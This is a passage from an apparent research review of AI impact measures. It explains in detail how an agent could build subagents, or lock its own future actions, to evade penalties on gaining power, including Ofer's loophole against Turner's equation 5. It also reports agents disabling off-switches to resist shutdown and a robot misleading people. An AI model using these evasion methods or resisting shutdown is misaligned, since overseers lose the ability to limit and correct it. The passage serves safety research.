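The comparison makes what is left of the penalty look better than it is. Armstrong and Levinstein chose their billions of facts so that almost any expansion by the AI would disturb some of them, but nobody chose the auxiliary rewards for that purpose. In the corridor with the teleporters, the baseline attainable utility is 72.9. If the red-button reward counts any robot, a subagent that has learned to teleport could collect 90, so the pair's excess power is 17.1. The robot's own excess power is still zero, and the subagent collects none of the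 auxiliary reward on its way to the blue button. Armstrong also warns that a subagent that has become powerful without affecting the auxiliary rewards could later take complete control of them.

The subagent's goal doesn't restrain it either. In a comment on *Appendix*, Armstrong points out that the subagent has exactly the same goal as its builder, the task reward minus the penalty, but the penalty still refers to the builder. The subagent therefore has a reason to manage the builder's abilities, by helping or weakening it, and no reason to limit its own abilities.

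### Giving away the legs

Armstrong tests the limit on losses in a second grid, where the red button lies off the long corridor, fifteen turns from the robot. The baseline attainable utility is 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.206, and the robot incurs a penalty whenever it is more than fifteen turns from the button. The robot can build a subagent and send it straight to the blue button. The robot is still at its starting square with all its abilities, so the robot and subagent together have lost nothing, even though the move looks like an evasion.

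The limit starts to matter if the loose parts include no legs. The robot then has to give the subagent its own legs and can no longer move. If the subagent is independent, there are two possibilities:

- **The subagent does not press the red button within fifteen turns.** The robot cannot get it pressed in that time, and its attainable utility falls below the baseline. If the subagent never goes there, the loss is the full 0.206 on every turn.
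- **The subagent presses the red button within fifteen turns.** The robot's attainable utility stays at or above 0.206 until then. But the button pays only once, so afterwards the attainable utility is zero and the robot loses 0.206 on every turn.

A loss of 0.206 on every turn from the next one onwards adds up to about 1.85 after discounting. Pressing the blue button gives a reward of at most 1, so at *λ* = 1 the robot would do better not to build the subagent.

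An obedient subagent avoids the problem. As long as it stays close enough, the robot can order it to the red button, which keeps the robot's attainable utility at 0.206 or more. The robot can then send it past the red button to the blue one. The robot is therefore better off with a subagent that ignores it when the penalty limits gains, but needs one that obeys when the penalty limits losses and the robot has given something up.

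In the independent subagent's case, the inequality can also be strict. If the subagent has the legs and is still within fifteen turns of the red button, the pair could press the button in time, so the pair's loss is zero, while the robot's loss is still 0.206. A limit on losses can therefore be stricter than the designers need, but it never allows the pair to lose more than the robot's own penalty.

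### Counting both directions

With the absolute value, the robot has to satisfy both limits. Armstrong compares this to holding cash. If the auxiliary reward were the amount of cash he had on him, he could spend his cash to keep the amount low but carry a bank card so that he could always get more.

Suppose the robot in the grid could originally reach the red button in eight turns and has given the subagent the only set of legs. The robot never asks the subagent to press the button, but the subagent must be ready to do so in exactly eight turns if asked. From three squares away, it would wait five turns and then walk. This keeps the robot's attainable utility at 0.430. If the subagent wandered ten squares away, that utility would fall by 0.082 to 0.349, even if the subagent would respond immediately. The subagent must therefore stay within eight squares of the button.

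In the discussion of *Appendix*, Flo asked why a subagent would be only mildly constrained if weakening the first robot incurred a large penalty. A promise like this one lets the subagent take away the robot's own means of reaching the button if it offers a replacement of equal value.

*In theory*, another post in Armstrong's sequence, gives a general condition for such a replacement. For each auxiliary reward, the subagent needs one response that would leave the robot at or above the baseline and another that would leave it at or below. Some response between the two should then match the baseline exactly. Suppose the subagent has disabled the robot, so that the robot can only ask for help or do nothing. Immediate help would be worth 0.9 and a refusal nothing. A subagent that would help with probability 0.478, and otherwise refuse for good, gives the robot an attainable utility of 0.430.

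The post adds that the subagent can see which auxiliary reward the robot is pursuing, so it needs only a suitable response to each one rather than a single behaviour that matches them all. As with the stepwise baseline, an inexact match is enough if the robot's other useful options would incur a larger penalty.

The extreme case is a subagent built around the robot, with the robot sealed inside. The subagent has promised to obey certain orders that the robot will never give. Armstrong considers this subagent to be just the original robot with fewer restrictions.

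### Three measures compared

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives these verdicts for the inaction baseline. The last column follows from the proof.

| Measure | What it counts | Can the agent build a subagent? | Does the subagent neutralise the penalty? | What the designers can still limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in facts about the world | Yes | No | Changes in those facts, whoever causes them |
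| Relative reachability | Lost ability to reach states | Yes | No | The pair's losses |
| Attainable utility | Gained and lost ability to collect auxiliary rewards | Probably | Mostly | The pair's losses, and the auxiliary reward they actually collect |

"Twenty billion questions" allows the agent to build a subagent because a machine sitting in a laboratory changes few of the facts on the list. The penalty begins when the machine does something. For example, if it covers the South Pole with floodlights, the full difference from the baseline, where the Pole is still dark, is penalized. Relative reachability also allows the agent to build a subagent, as long as the states do not include details of the agent and its subagents. Armstrong says only that attainable utility "probably" allows it, because building a machine usually changes what the builder can do, so the builder has to design the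 machine to cancel that change.

The last two rows differ because one counts gains, not because one uses rewards instead of states. Relative reachability would have the same weakness if it used the absolute value, which complicates Turner and colleagues' argument for making that change.

Krakovna and colleagues found a good reason to penalize gains as well as losses. With the inaction baseline, agents using the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the off-switch, while agents using the absolute versions, which also count gains, left it alone. But a subagent can undo this benefit. Suppose the agent can collect the auxiliary rewards only while it is running, and the designers switch it off after it has built an independent subagent. The agent's attainable utility is then zero in both the actual world and the baseline, so it incurs no penalty even though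 the subagent is still running.

### The wrong way round

Armstrong thinks the reverse of these two results would have been better for keeping an AI's impact low. The main fear about a very capable agent is that it will become too powerful, and a subagent lets it evade the limit on gaining power. The limit that still holds prevents the agent and its subagent from becoming too weak. He therefore thinks subagents undermine the purpose of attainable utility preservation much more than that of relative reachability, which was meant to keep many states within reach.

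The result is more encouraging for ordinary side effects. Suppose an auxiliary reward requires a whole vase that the robot can reach in three turns, so the attainable utility is 0.729. If an independent subagent breaks the vase and nobody can repair it, the attainable utility falls to zero. The robot loses 0.729, as if it had broken the vase itself. A limit on losses therefore covers this kind of damage without a rule about who is responsible.

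But the limit protects only the ability to have a whole vase. If the subagent can make an identical vase and promises to deliver it within three turns of a request, the attainable utility stays at 0.729. The robot never makes the request, so the vase is never replaced. Naiff and Goel argue more generally that a powerful enough agent can take high-impact actions and still keep its ability to achieve goals, because it has many actions to choose from. They think subagents do not break reachability measures directly, but the extra power that a subagent makes possible can. They expect "twenty billion questions" to be less affected, though a more powerful agent could do more harm under that measure too.

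Turner was more hopeful in his comments on *Appendix*. He agreed that an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop matching what it can really do, but he thought designers should be able to define an agent's own power cleanly enough to prevent this. He compared the problem to the easier version of wireheading (an agent interfering with its own reward signal), which comes from a design choice rather than from the difficulty of specifying human values.

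### How far the examples generalise

The result on losses is a guarantee, but the result on gains shows only that no such guarantee exists. The practical danger therefore depends on whether an agent can find a subagent that exploits the lack of a guarantee on gains.

Armstrong divides the problem into the smallest penalty that a cleverly designed subagent must incur, the penalty for each step of building it, and the restrictions on it afterwards. *In theory* addresses the first part by assuming that the agent can build the whole subagent in one action and that the subagent can see the agent's policy. Armstrong says his argument is most open to criticism on the construction steps, because he has no general proof that an agent can complete them without a penalty.

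The construction for the red button resembles the one in the teleporter corridor. The robot programs the subagent to do nothing until it sees that the robot is not heading for the button. After that, the subagent may do anything except step on the button or take orders.

A commenter objected that this program is circular, because the subagent's behaviour depends on which action is best for reaching the button, which in turn depends on the subagent's behaviour. Armstrong replied that the robot knows the program because it wrote it, and could also let the subagent read its mind. The commenter objected that mind-reading breaks the usual assumption that an agent's thinking is separate from its environment. The grid doesn't need mind-reading, though, because the subagent can follow a physical rule and get out of the way whenever the robot moves towards the red button. Moving towards the button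 is then the best way to reach it, and any other move shows that the robot is doing something else. Such a rule is harder to write when the same first move is best for two auxiliary rewards.

Losses can also restrict a subagent more tightly as the number of auxiliary rewards grows. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor, with one button eight squares to its left and another eight squares to its right. Each button has its own auxiliary reward, with a baseline of 0.430. If the robot gives the subagent the only legs, the subagent has to stay within eight squares of both buttons to avoid a loss. Only the middle square meets that condition, so the subagent could not do the robot's task without causing a loss. If the loose parts include a second set of legs, the robot can stay in the middle and the subagent can go anywhere. A subagent that had learned to teleport could also leave without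 causing a loss, because it could return in time from any distance.

The limit on actual outcomes is usually looser. The pair would breach it only if, while pursuing another goal, they collected more of an auxiliary reward than the robot could have collected by pursuing that reward directly. Turner and colleagues' random rewards gave each state a value between 0 and 1. A machine that ignored such a reward would collect about 0.5 per turn on average, while a robot that pursued it could often stay in a state worth much more. Naiff and Goel also describe the remaining restrictions on a subagent as loose.

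The construction may be easier or harder in a world that changes by itself. The baseline attainable utility then changes from turn to turn, and the subagent has to keep its promises in line with what the robot would be able to do if it had never acted. In *Appendix*, Armstrong says his approach also works with the inaction baseline, but he calls that baseline less clean than the stepwise one, especially in a dynamic world.

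Even without a second machine, the agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do later. In the red-button grid, the robot could lock its legs so that it could not turn while walking. It could then take the short corridor to the blue button, because it could not turn aside and press the red one. A penalty on gains would be zero throughout, while a penalty on losses would be 0.430 for as long as the robot could not reach the red button. Armstrong regards the subagent as an especially clear case of this general problem, because the agent that builds it can choose very precisely what the subagent will refuse to do.

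## Penalising an agent for becoming better at its own goal

In his comments on *Appendix*, Turner promised to propose partial solutions to the subagent problem. He published one on 27 February 2020, three days after Armstrong's illustrated account. Turner's proposal drops the auxiliary rewards and measures how well the agent could pursue its own reward. Building a subagent can leave the agent's access to a red button unchanged, but if the subagent is very good at the agent's own task, building it should make the agent better at that task, and the penalty should reflect the gain.

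### Why use the agent's own reward

Turner began with an auxiliary reward of 1 for every turn the agent is switched on. The ability to survive is a good stand-in for power, because an agent that gathers resources, blocks its own shutdown or takes over the world becomes better at staying on. He thought that if designers also let both futures run for a week before comparing them, the penalty would cover all the classic stories of AI catastrophe without any information about human values.

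A clever agent could still get round the penalty by building a machine that monitors its behaviour. If the agent ever started pursuing survival for its own sake, the machine would cut the agent's chances of survival back to their original level. The agent's measured power would then stay constant while its real power grew.

Turner's repair relies on the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that agents with badly chosen goals cause catastrophes because power helps them reach those goals. An agent seeks power so that it can collect more of its own reward, *R*. If it is penalised for becoming better at collecting *R*, it has no reason to seek power. The trick with the survival reward worked because the agent could pursue *R* separately from surviving, which is impossible when the penalty is based on *R* itself.

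One might object that the agent maximises *R* minus a penalty, not *R* itself. Turner answers that subtracting a penalty can never raise a value, so in every state

*V*_R(*s*) ≥ *V*_AUP(*s*),

where *V*_AUP is the most the agent can expect after penalties. Designers who keep the left side low therefore also keep the right side low. Turner accepts that the right side could still rise until it meets the left.

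### From equation 2 to equation 5

Turner's equation 1 is the scaled attainable-utility penalty with a single auxiliary reward. The next four equations all use *R* alone. Write *G*(*a*) for the gain in future ability from taking action *a* instead of doing nothing, which is the expected *V*_R of the next state after *a* minus the expected *V*_R of the next state after ∅. The agent's reward at each step is then *R*(*s*, *a*) minus *λ* times one of these penalties:

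- Equation 2: | *Q*_R(*s*, *a*) − *Q*_R(*s*, ∅) | / *Q*_R(*s*, ∅)
- Equation 3: | *G*(*a*) | / *Q*_R(*s*, ∅)
- Equation 4: | *G*(*a*) | / ( *V*_R(*s*) − *Q*_R(*s*, ∅) )
- Equation 5: max( *G*(*a*), 0 ) / ( *V*_R(*s*) − *Q*_R(*s*, ∅) )

The table shows the penalties for four actions, before multiplying by *λ*, with *γ* = 0.9. The lever gives a reward of 1 every time the robot pulls it. The button gives a reward of 1 only once, on the move that presses it, so a button three moves away is worth 0.9² = 0.81.

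| Equation | Pull the lever | Press the button | Step towards the button from three moves away | Step away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 0 |

Equation 2 penalises the robot for pulling the lever, even though this doesn't change its ability to earn reward. This happens because *Q* includes the immediate reward, so any action that earns reward looks like a gain in ability. Equation 3 removes the immediate reward and compares only what the agent could do afterwards. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this change is safe only if the agent can safely grab as much reward as possible in a single step, because the penalty no longer covers that.

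Equation 4 changes the penalty's denominator to what the agent loses by idling for one turn. The old denominator grows with the agent's power, so the penalty shrinks just when the gains become dangerous. Turner thought an agent might raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 just by being more useful and taking simple precautions, whereas going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people. If the designers plan to switch the agent off in five minutes, one idle turn barely changes its prospects, so the unscaled penalty for blocking the shutdown is close to zero. The new denominator is equally small, so dividing by it restores the penalty. Where doing nothing is already the best action, the denominator is zero, and Turner's rule is that the agent should do nothing.

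If the absolute value is kept, pressing the button now incurs a penalty of 10 because the robot has used up its only source of reward. Equation 5 fixes this by counting only increases. Turner saw no reason to penalise decreases once the auxiliary rewards were gone. The agent already has a reason to preserve its access to *R*, and many cautious plans reduce that access.

Turner thought even a randomly selected action would do for ∅, as long as this default did not systematically help the agent gain ability. For *λ*, he relied on his earlier theorem that designers will avoid catastrophe if they lower *λ* slowly from a high value until the agent becomes useful, provided every catastrophic plan incurs a penalty at least, say, ten times that of the most impactful plan they would want.

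### One off-switch

Turner ran one test, on the "Correction" grid from the 2019 experiments, where the agent shuts down after two turns unless it disables a switch. Under the original version, the agent disabled the switch and finished the level whenever *λ* was at most 1. Its only substantial penalty came from finishing the level, which removes its ability to collect any auxiliary reward, so it received a reward of 1 minus a penalty of about *λ*. Under equation 5, the agent resisted shutdown only when *λ* was at most 0.125, because the efficient moves leading up to the finish were penalised, although finishing the level no longer was.

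The two penalties have different units, so the lower threshold doesn't by itself show an eightfold improvement. Equation 5 applies a penalty of roughly *λ* for each efficient step, so a route with eight such steps before a reward of 1 would have a threshold near one eighth whether or not it involved a switch. An agent that never moves also passes this test, because the right behaviour is to let the shutdown happen. The grid also contains nothing the agent could use to build a subagent.

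Turner called the run a sanity check and said it was an open question whether equation 5 would produce mild behaviour in richer environments. Krakovna proposed a more informative test, in which the agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. She wanted to see the agent choose the first outcome as the designers lowered *λ*, instead of jumping from doing nothing to taking over the world.

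### How the subagent returns

Turner considered a subagent that keeps *Q*_R(*s*, *a*) close to *Q*_R(*s*, ∅) from then on. He argued that the agent would have no reason to build one, because a subagent that restricts the agent's ability to collect *R* also stops the agent from collecting it.

A commenter replied that *a* and ∅ in the formula are the original agent's actions. The subagent only has to cripple its builder so that all the builder's actions have the same effect, and can then pursue *R* freely. Suppose the subagent collects 1 per turn forever. Then *V*_R is 10 whatever the builder does, and both *G*(*a*) and the denominator are zero for every action. Turner's rule for a zero denominator tells the builder to do nothing, which it already planned to do.

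This removes the penalty once the subagent is running. Turner hoped the penalty would apply earlier, when the agent acquires such a powerful helper. But *V*_R is the value of the best available plan, so if that plan is to build a subagent, *V*_R includes it from the start. Armstrong made this point when a reader asked how an agent under a heavy penalty could gain the power to build one. He replied that the agent's potential power already includes everything it could accumulate with its best strategy, and that the penalty is supposed to stop it from turning potential power into actual power.

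Suppose the subagent takes three turns to build. At the start, *V*_R is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. After the first turn of work it is 8.1, compared with 7.29 if the agent had paused. After the second it is 9, compared with 8.1, and after the third it is 10, compared with 9. So the subagent's value of 10 enters the formula only as differences of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, each the value of avoiding one turn's delay.

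A commenter called Ofer found a way to remove even those differences, and Armstrong described it in a private message that Turner published with his permission. The agent first writes the subagent's program, which depends on *N*, the number of turns the agent needs to finish the work.

- If the agent finishes in *N* turns, the subagent restrains it for one turn and then maximises *R*.
- If the agent finishes in *N* + 1 turns, the subagent maximises *R* immediately.

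With *N* = 3, the subagent starts collecting reward on turn 5 in both cases. At the beginning of turn 4, *V*_R is 0.9 × 10 = 9 whether the agent has just finished or has paused and still has one turn of work left, so the gain from finishing is zero. The gain is also zero on the earlier turns, because a pause on any of them delays completion by one turn and the program cancels that delay. From turn 4 onwards the agent does nothing, so the penalty compares ∅ with ∅ and is again zero. The agent avoids the whole penalty by accepting a delay of one turn.

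Armstrong assumed that building the subagent is "close to optimal" for *R*. The word "close" matters under equations 4 and 5 because, if pausing ties for the best action, the denominator is zero and Turner's rule makes the agent pause. The construction works if another plan is slightly better than both pausing and building the subagent, because the denominator is then positive and the gain from building is still zero. The agent would incur the full penalty for the better plan, so it has a reason to prefer building the subagent.

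Turner replied that the choice of auxiliary reward no longer mattered, and that the agent was now exploiting the exact way the formula measured inaction. Ofer's problem had survived all of Turner's other improvements, which Turner took as weak evidence that it was harder than the other problems.

A reader proposed replacing ∅ with a random action. A builder that stood still would then no longer match the comparison, so it would have to incur a penalty or give its subagent random orders. Turner worried that the agent might predict the random choice. Someone replied that designers could calculate the expected result under a random policy instead of drawing an action. The reader gave up the idea because an agent with many possible actions can arrange for most of them to make the subagent pursue *R*, so that a random order does no harm to its plan.

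### What the penalty charges for

Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, made a criticism of equation 5 that does not involve subagents. He considered a deterministic world in which *R* depends only on the state, and an agent that follows the best policy for *R*. The denominator then equals *γ* times the numerator, so the penalty is *λ*/*γ* at every step. This is the 1.11 in the table for a step towards the button. Shah summed the penalties without discounting and got an infinite total. With *γ* = 0.9 and ordinary discounting, the total is about 11.1*λ*.

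The penalty per step doesn't depend on how much power the agent gains. If a harmless walk to a button and a plan to take over a country are each the best plan available, they receive the same penalty per step. Turner's guarantee requires catastrophic plans to receive a much larger penalty than reasonable ones, but by Shah's calculation, the formula doesn't separate them unless the reasonable plan is much worse than the best possible one.

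Shah suspected that the odd denominator was to blame, so he also tried a constant scale in a world that stands still when the agent does nothing. For an agent whose actions are never worse than ∅, nearly all the terms cancel. The agent then behaves as if its reward in each state were

*R*(*s*) − *k* · *V*_R(*s*), where *k* = *λ*(1 − *γ*)/*γ*.

The agent receives a penalty proportional to how good its position is. Shah thought this was closer to satisficing, in which an agent settles for a good enough result, or to quantilization, in which it picks at random from the better plans. He would prefer to use one of those two methods, which are simpler.

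In his view, the auxiliary rewards had served as a proxy for power. An agent that follows the best plan for *R* in a predictable world never finds itself better off than it expected. But it isn't following the best plan for the auxiliary rewards, so its ability to collect them changes as it acts, and those changes track power fairly well. Subagents can game this proxy, but without the auxiliary rewards there is hardly a proxy left, and the instruction amounts to pursuing *R* but not in the long term.

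Turner defended the concept more than the formula. He imagined telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month, but threatening to fire him if he increased production capacity or upgraded the machines. The manager could still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel supplier whose steel caused fewer defects. Shah also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming better able to cure it. Turner called these good questions and said he still thought the idea had some merit.

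Another reader found a fault in the scaling. When the best available action is extremely good, the denominator is large, so smaller gains incur little penalty. An action with a gain of 10 incurs a penalty of 0.1*λ* if idling for a turn would lose 100, but the whole *λ* if idling would lose 10. An agent might therefore create an enormous opportunity, then pass it up for a smaller but still dangerous gain. The reader's example was an agent that gives up its chance to colonise distant galaxies in exchange for total control of the Milky Way. Turner replied that designers could keep the reward between 0 and 1, and that a reasonable plan would usually earn at least a fifth of the maximum, which should leave a buffer.

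Krakovna's objections concerned side effects. A penalty on losing the ability to collect random rewards can stop an agent from breaking a vase, but an agent penalised only for getting better at its own task can break anything irrelevant to that task without penalty. She gave the example of an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. The AI is penalised for reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at designing viruses. If a virus escapes and causes a pandemic, the AI is not penalised, because the pandemic does not improve its ability to design viruses.

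She also expected that a formula setting the task reward directly against itself would produce an agent that either does nothing or ignores the penalty, depending on *λ*. She wanted to disagree publicly so that nobody would mistake the own-goal version for the accepted state of the art.

Turner accepted much of this. He had been thinking about superintelligent agents, and he considered their pursuit of power the main danger. He argued that such an agent would leave vases alone as long as people had power over it, because breaking them would get it into trouble. Random rewards would not restrain it, since it could keep its measured abilities constant with a subagent or something similar. He called the own-goal penalty "wildly inappropriate" for problems like SafeLife, and agreed that Shah and others had given good reasons to think the equations didn't work as well as he had hoped.

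The virus example shows that an agent can do great harm without gaining power, whatever the details of the equation. Krakovna doubted the catastrophic convergence conjecture for this reason. Pandemics and accidental nuclear wars can happen without anyone taking over the world. So even a perfect own-goal penalty would need another measure alongside it to cover losses.

### Restrictions without a subagent

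None of this requires a subagent. Armstrong argued in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can evade any penalty defined by its possible future actions by restricting those actions. The robot that limits its own legs so that it cannot turn does this partly, and the robot sealed inside its successor does it completely.

A subagent is hard to distinguish from any other restriction. In one of Armstrong's pictures, a boulder replaces the subagent and rolls past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to go south, because its momentum rules that out. But a simple machine's program can rule out going south just as firmly, so a designer who wanted to count what the machine "could" do would need a reason to treat it differently from the boulder.

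Armstrong also mentioned Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Ulysses expected to want to steer towards the song, so the ropes prevented something he would have done. The robot has no interest in the red button and would never walk there, so its restriction changes only the number in the formula.

### Inconsistency over time

An agent that accepts a loss to restrict its own future actions has preferences that conflict with those of its future self. Such conflicts usually come from discounting. Lattimore and Hutter, in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, describe it as well known that discounting can make agents change their preferences over time. For example, a person may prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but take the £100 when the thirtieth day arrives. A constant discount factor *γ* never causes this reversal, because each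 extra day of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Armstrong's robot has inconsistent preferences over time even though its *γ* is constant.

He showed this on a new grid where the robot starts seven steps from the red button. The blue button gives a reward of *r* when the robot first reaches it, and the auxiliary reward for the red button is *p*. A short route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three squares of the red one. A long route takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 squares away before coming back. The robot also has a free action that prevents it from moving south for the next *n* turns, where *n* is more than 30. To reach the red button after that, the robot would have to walk to the point directly above the button, wait until it could move south again, and take three steps south.

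The table uses the stepwise baseline with *γ* = 0.9, *r* = 2, *p* = 1, *λ* = 1 and *n* = 31.

| Plan | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route | 0.016 | 2(*γ*⁷ − *γ*³⁰) ≈ 0.872 | −0.856 |
| Short route | 0.861 | 2(*γ*³ − *γ*⁷) ≈ 0.501 | 0.360 |
| Lock, then short route | 0.861 | *γ*⁷ − *γ*³⁴ ≈ 0.450 | 0.410 |

The robot does best by locking itself. It incurs one penalty for the ability it gives up and can then walk past the red button without further penalty. Armstrong regards this kind of inconsistency as a defect because others can exploit it. If the agent will give up reward to bind its future self, someone can sell it the means to do so.

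In this example, Armstrong discounts the reward but adds up the penalties without discounting them. If both are discounted, the short route incurs a penalty of only about 0.356 and the lock is no longer worthwhile. But this lock gives up far more ability than necessary. A finer one would impose just enough delay to keep the red button exactly seven turns away at every point of the walk, and it would incur no penalty with or without discounting. The inaction baseline has the same weakness, as in the case of the robot that could not turn.

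In a follow-up, Armstrong asked whether the problem came from the penalty's stepwise baseline, which resets every turn, or from its maximum over the agent's own policies. He concluded that it was the maximum. If the penalty depends only on how the environment works, the current state, and either a fixed baseline state or the previous state, it is an ordinary reward function, and an agent maximising it gains nothing by restricting its own future actions. But if the penalty also depends on the set *A* of actions open to the agent, removing "south" from *A* can lower it. The agent can't lower its penalty this way under measures that don't depend on *A*, such as "Twenty billion questions".

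### The lock as part of the state

Shah found this slightly puzzling, since attainable utility preservation gives the agent a reward that depends only on the current situation and its action, and such rewards normally produce consistent behaviour. He thought the reason was that Armstrong had left the lock out of the model. The lock affected the penalty, but the modelled state didn't record whether it was open or shut. A correct description needs a variable for the restriction, just as the state has to include a subagent's memory before the subagent's promises make sense.

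For a robot three squares north of the red button, the attainable utility is 0.729*p* if the lock is open and lower if it is shut. Treating the open and shut cases as separate states removes the formal inconsistency.

However, the robot still uses the lock. In Armstrong's version of the argument, the agent no longer has an incentive to change its future self's actions, but it puts its future self into a state where some of those actions have no effect. Shah describes the problem as the penalty now depending on the lock variable, which intuitively it shouldn't. Designers could compute the penalty as if every lock were open, but they would then need a rule for telling locks from other features of the world, such as walls, broken legs and boulders. Writing that rule is as hard as recognising a subagent.

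One reader suggested that the whole difficulty might come from modelling the agent as separate from its environment. In such a model, an agent's decision to restrict its own behaviour is an internal change, and the penalty covers only external ones. Turner found this plausible, and so thought it somewhat more likely than not that no clean solution existed, though he said he had not yet thought hard about finding one.

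Armstrong wrote that agents can undermine the measure by restricting their own future actions. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive to do so. They disagreed about how likely such a fix was. Turner observed that people had declared attainable utility preservation doomed several times before, and that each problem had turned out to be a fixable design choice. Armstrong replied that people had proposed many impact measures and he had always found a way to break them. He conceded that, to his surprise, half of this one had survived, the limit on losing power.

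Later work has not settled the matter. In 2023 Naiff and Goel still described subagents as a way round penalties on gaining ability. By 2021 Armstrong was writing about AI systems that learn which features of the world to preserve. Turner has since added a warning that his proposal treats a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal, which he now considers a misconception. He thinks reward mostly determines how training changes a system, and the trained system need not try to maximise it. If so, a system trained with equation 5 might never look for Ofer's loophole, but its designers could not use the inequality between *V*_R and *V*_AUP to predict what it would do.

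## Measures and rules that cover other agents

A subagent can let its builder avoid a penalty on gaining power because the penalty depends on what the builder could do. Designers could measure something else, such as the state of the world or what people can still do. They could also restrict which agents the builder may create.

### Measuring the world alone

Under the inaction baseline, "twenty billion questions" counts every listed fact that a subagent or a useful errand changes, so the two can receive the same penalty.

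Suppose nothing in a building happens at random and the position of a cup is on the list. With the AI off, one complete set of readings has a probability of 1. If the AI moves the cup to a shelf, the probability of that set drops to 0 and the probability of another rises to 1. The penalty is the largest difference in probability, so it is 1, the highest possible value. An AI that moved the cup and then filled the building with subagents would receive the same penalty. A weight λ high enough to prevent the second plan would therefore also stop the AI from only moving the cup.

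Randomness makes the measure more useful. Suppose the list's only entry is whether the county's electricity use is above its usual median, which has a probability of 0.5 without the AI. An errand that raises the probability to 0.51 incurs a penalty of 0.01, while a factory of subagents that raises it to 1 incurs a penalty of 0.5. Designers can therefore allow the errand and deter the factory. But if the factory ran on its own solar panels, the county's electricity reading would not change. The designers could add the panels to the list, but each precise entry of this kind makes the list more like the one with the cup.

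An impact measure could instead penalise each changed fact separately and add up the penalties. If an errand changes three facts and a takeover changes 3,000, the takeover's penalty is a thousand times as large. This would answer Armstrong's worry that a very detailed list of facts leaves the agent unable to do anything, as long as dangerous plans change far more facts than useful ones. But a subagent that has gained control of a power station and not yet used it may change fewer facts than a robot that tidies a kitchen. Researchers began to measure abilities to address this kind of danger.

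### Measuring what people can still do

A measure of ability can refer to someone other than the agent. *Be Considerate* (2021) connects the side-effect problem with research on environments that several agents share. A simple objective of this kind is

task reward + *β* · Σ_h *V*_h(*s*′),

where *V*_h is the discounted reward that person *h* could still obtain and *β* is a weight. Suppose a person could reach a door in three turns, which is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. If a subagent locks the door for good, the builder loses 0.729*β*, even if it is standing still with all its own abilities intact.

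This requires a list of rewards that the person might care about. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, deliberately avoid guessing what anyone actually wants. They consider a wide range of possible goals, each of them an event such as being in a certain room at a certain time. For each goal *g*, the robot estimates *V*_h(*s*, *g*), the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, given the mistakes people make and how others are likely to behave. The robot then combines these estimates into one figure for the person's power:

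*X*_h(*s*) = Σ_g *V*_h(*s*, *g*)^*ζ*,

*W*_h(*s*) = log₂ *X*_h(*s*).

A person who can choose any of four rooms and be sure of reaching it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. Heitzig and Potham set *ζ* above 1 so that the robot prefers reliable options. With *ζ* = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives *X* = 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives *X* = 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 0 bits.

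The robot's own reward at each step combines the figures for everyone:

*U*_r(*s*) = −( Σ_h *X*_h(*s*)^−*ξ* )^*η*.

With *ξ* = 1, the robot cannot make up for taking one person's last choice between two things by giving someone else more choices. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one drops to zero bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the sum stays above 1 however much the other gains. Setting *η* above 1 discourages the robot from trading people's power now for power later. The robot maximises the discounted total of these rewards "softly", meaning it usually picks better actions but not always the best. Heitzig and Potham hope this limits the damage if the metric leaves out something important.

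This objective counts damage done through a delegate. Suppose one person can reach four rooms and a subagent permanently locks two of them. With *ξ* = *η* = 1, *U*_r falls from −0.25 to −0.5. The formula doesn't depend on who locked the doors or compare the result with a no-op, so the agent that built the subagent gets −0.5 on every later turn, whether it moves or not. The builder would take this into account before building the subagent if its world model predicted the locked doors.

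Armstrong's trick of making promises is less dangerous here. The subagent could restore most of the person's measured power by offering to unlock either door as soon as the person asks. Such a promise is empty when the robot is the one being measured, because the robot never intends to ask, whereas a person may really do so. However, the version of the formula for a fully observable world assumes that people know how their surroundings respond to them, so it would credit the robot for an offer that nobody had told the person about.

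The objective does not directly limit the power of the robot or its subagents. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that shares all its research findings, some of which only the robot can understand and use. People gain power, but the robot may gain more. In the corridor with the teleporters, a subagent could learn to teleport without lowering the objective's value if everyone's options stayed the same. Any loss to people would count only once the robot's model predicted that the subagent would use its power against them.

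A robot with this objective may also disable its off-switch. According to Heitzig and Potham, a robot with a pause button and a destroy button will generally enable only the pause button, because a destroyed robot can no longer help anyone. If it estimates that it is very helpful, it may disable the pause button too. The same reasoning would apply to a helpful subagent. Heitzig and Potham also found that the robot might mislead people about how others will behave if the false beliefs made everyone more successful.

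The only experiment used a small grid in which a locked door separated a person from most of the squares. The robot did not know which square the person wanted to reach and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The grid contained no second machine and nothing the robot could use to build one. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the whole approach, and for tests in large environments with real people.

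### Requiring created agents to accept correction

Designers can also leave the impact measure unchanged and add a rule about the agents an AI creates. An agent is corrigible if it has no incentive to resist correction, including being shut down. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Armstrong and others, includes the requirement that any agents a corrigible agent creates also be corrigible.

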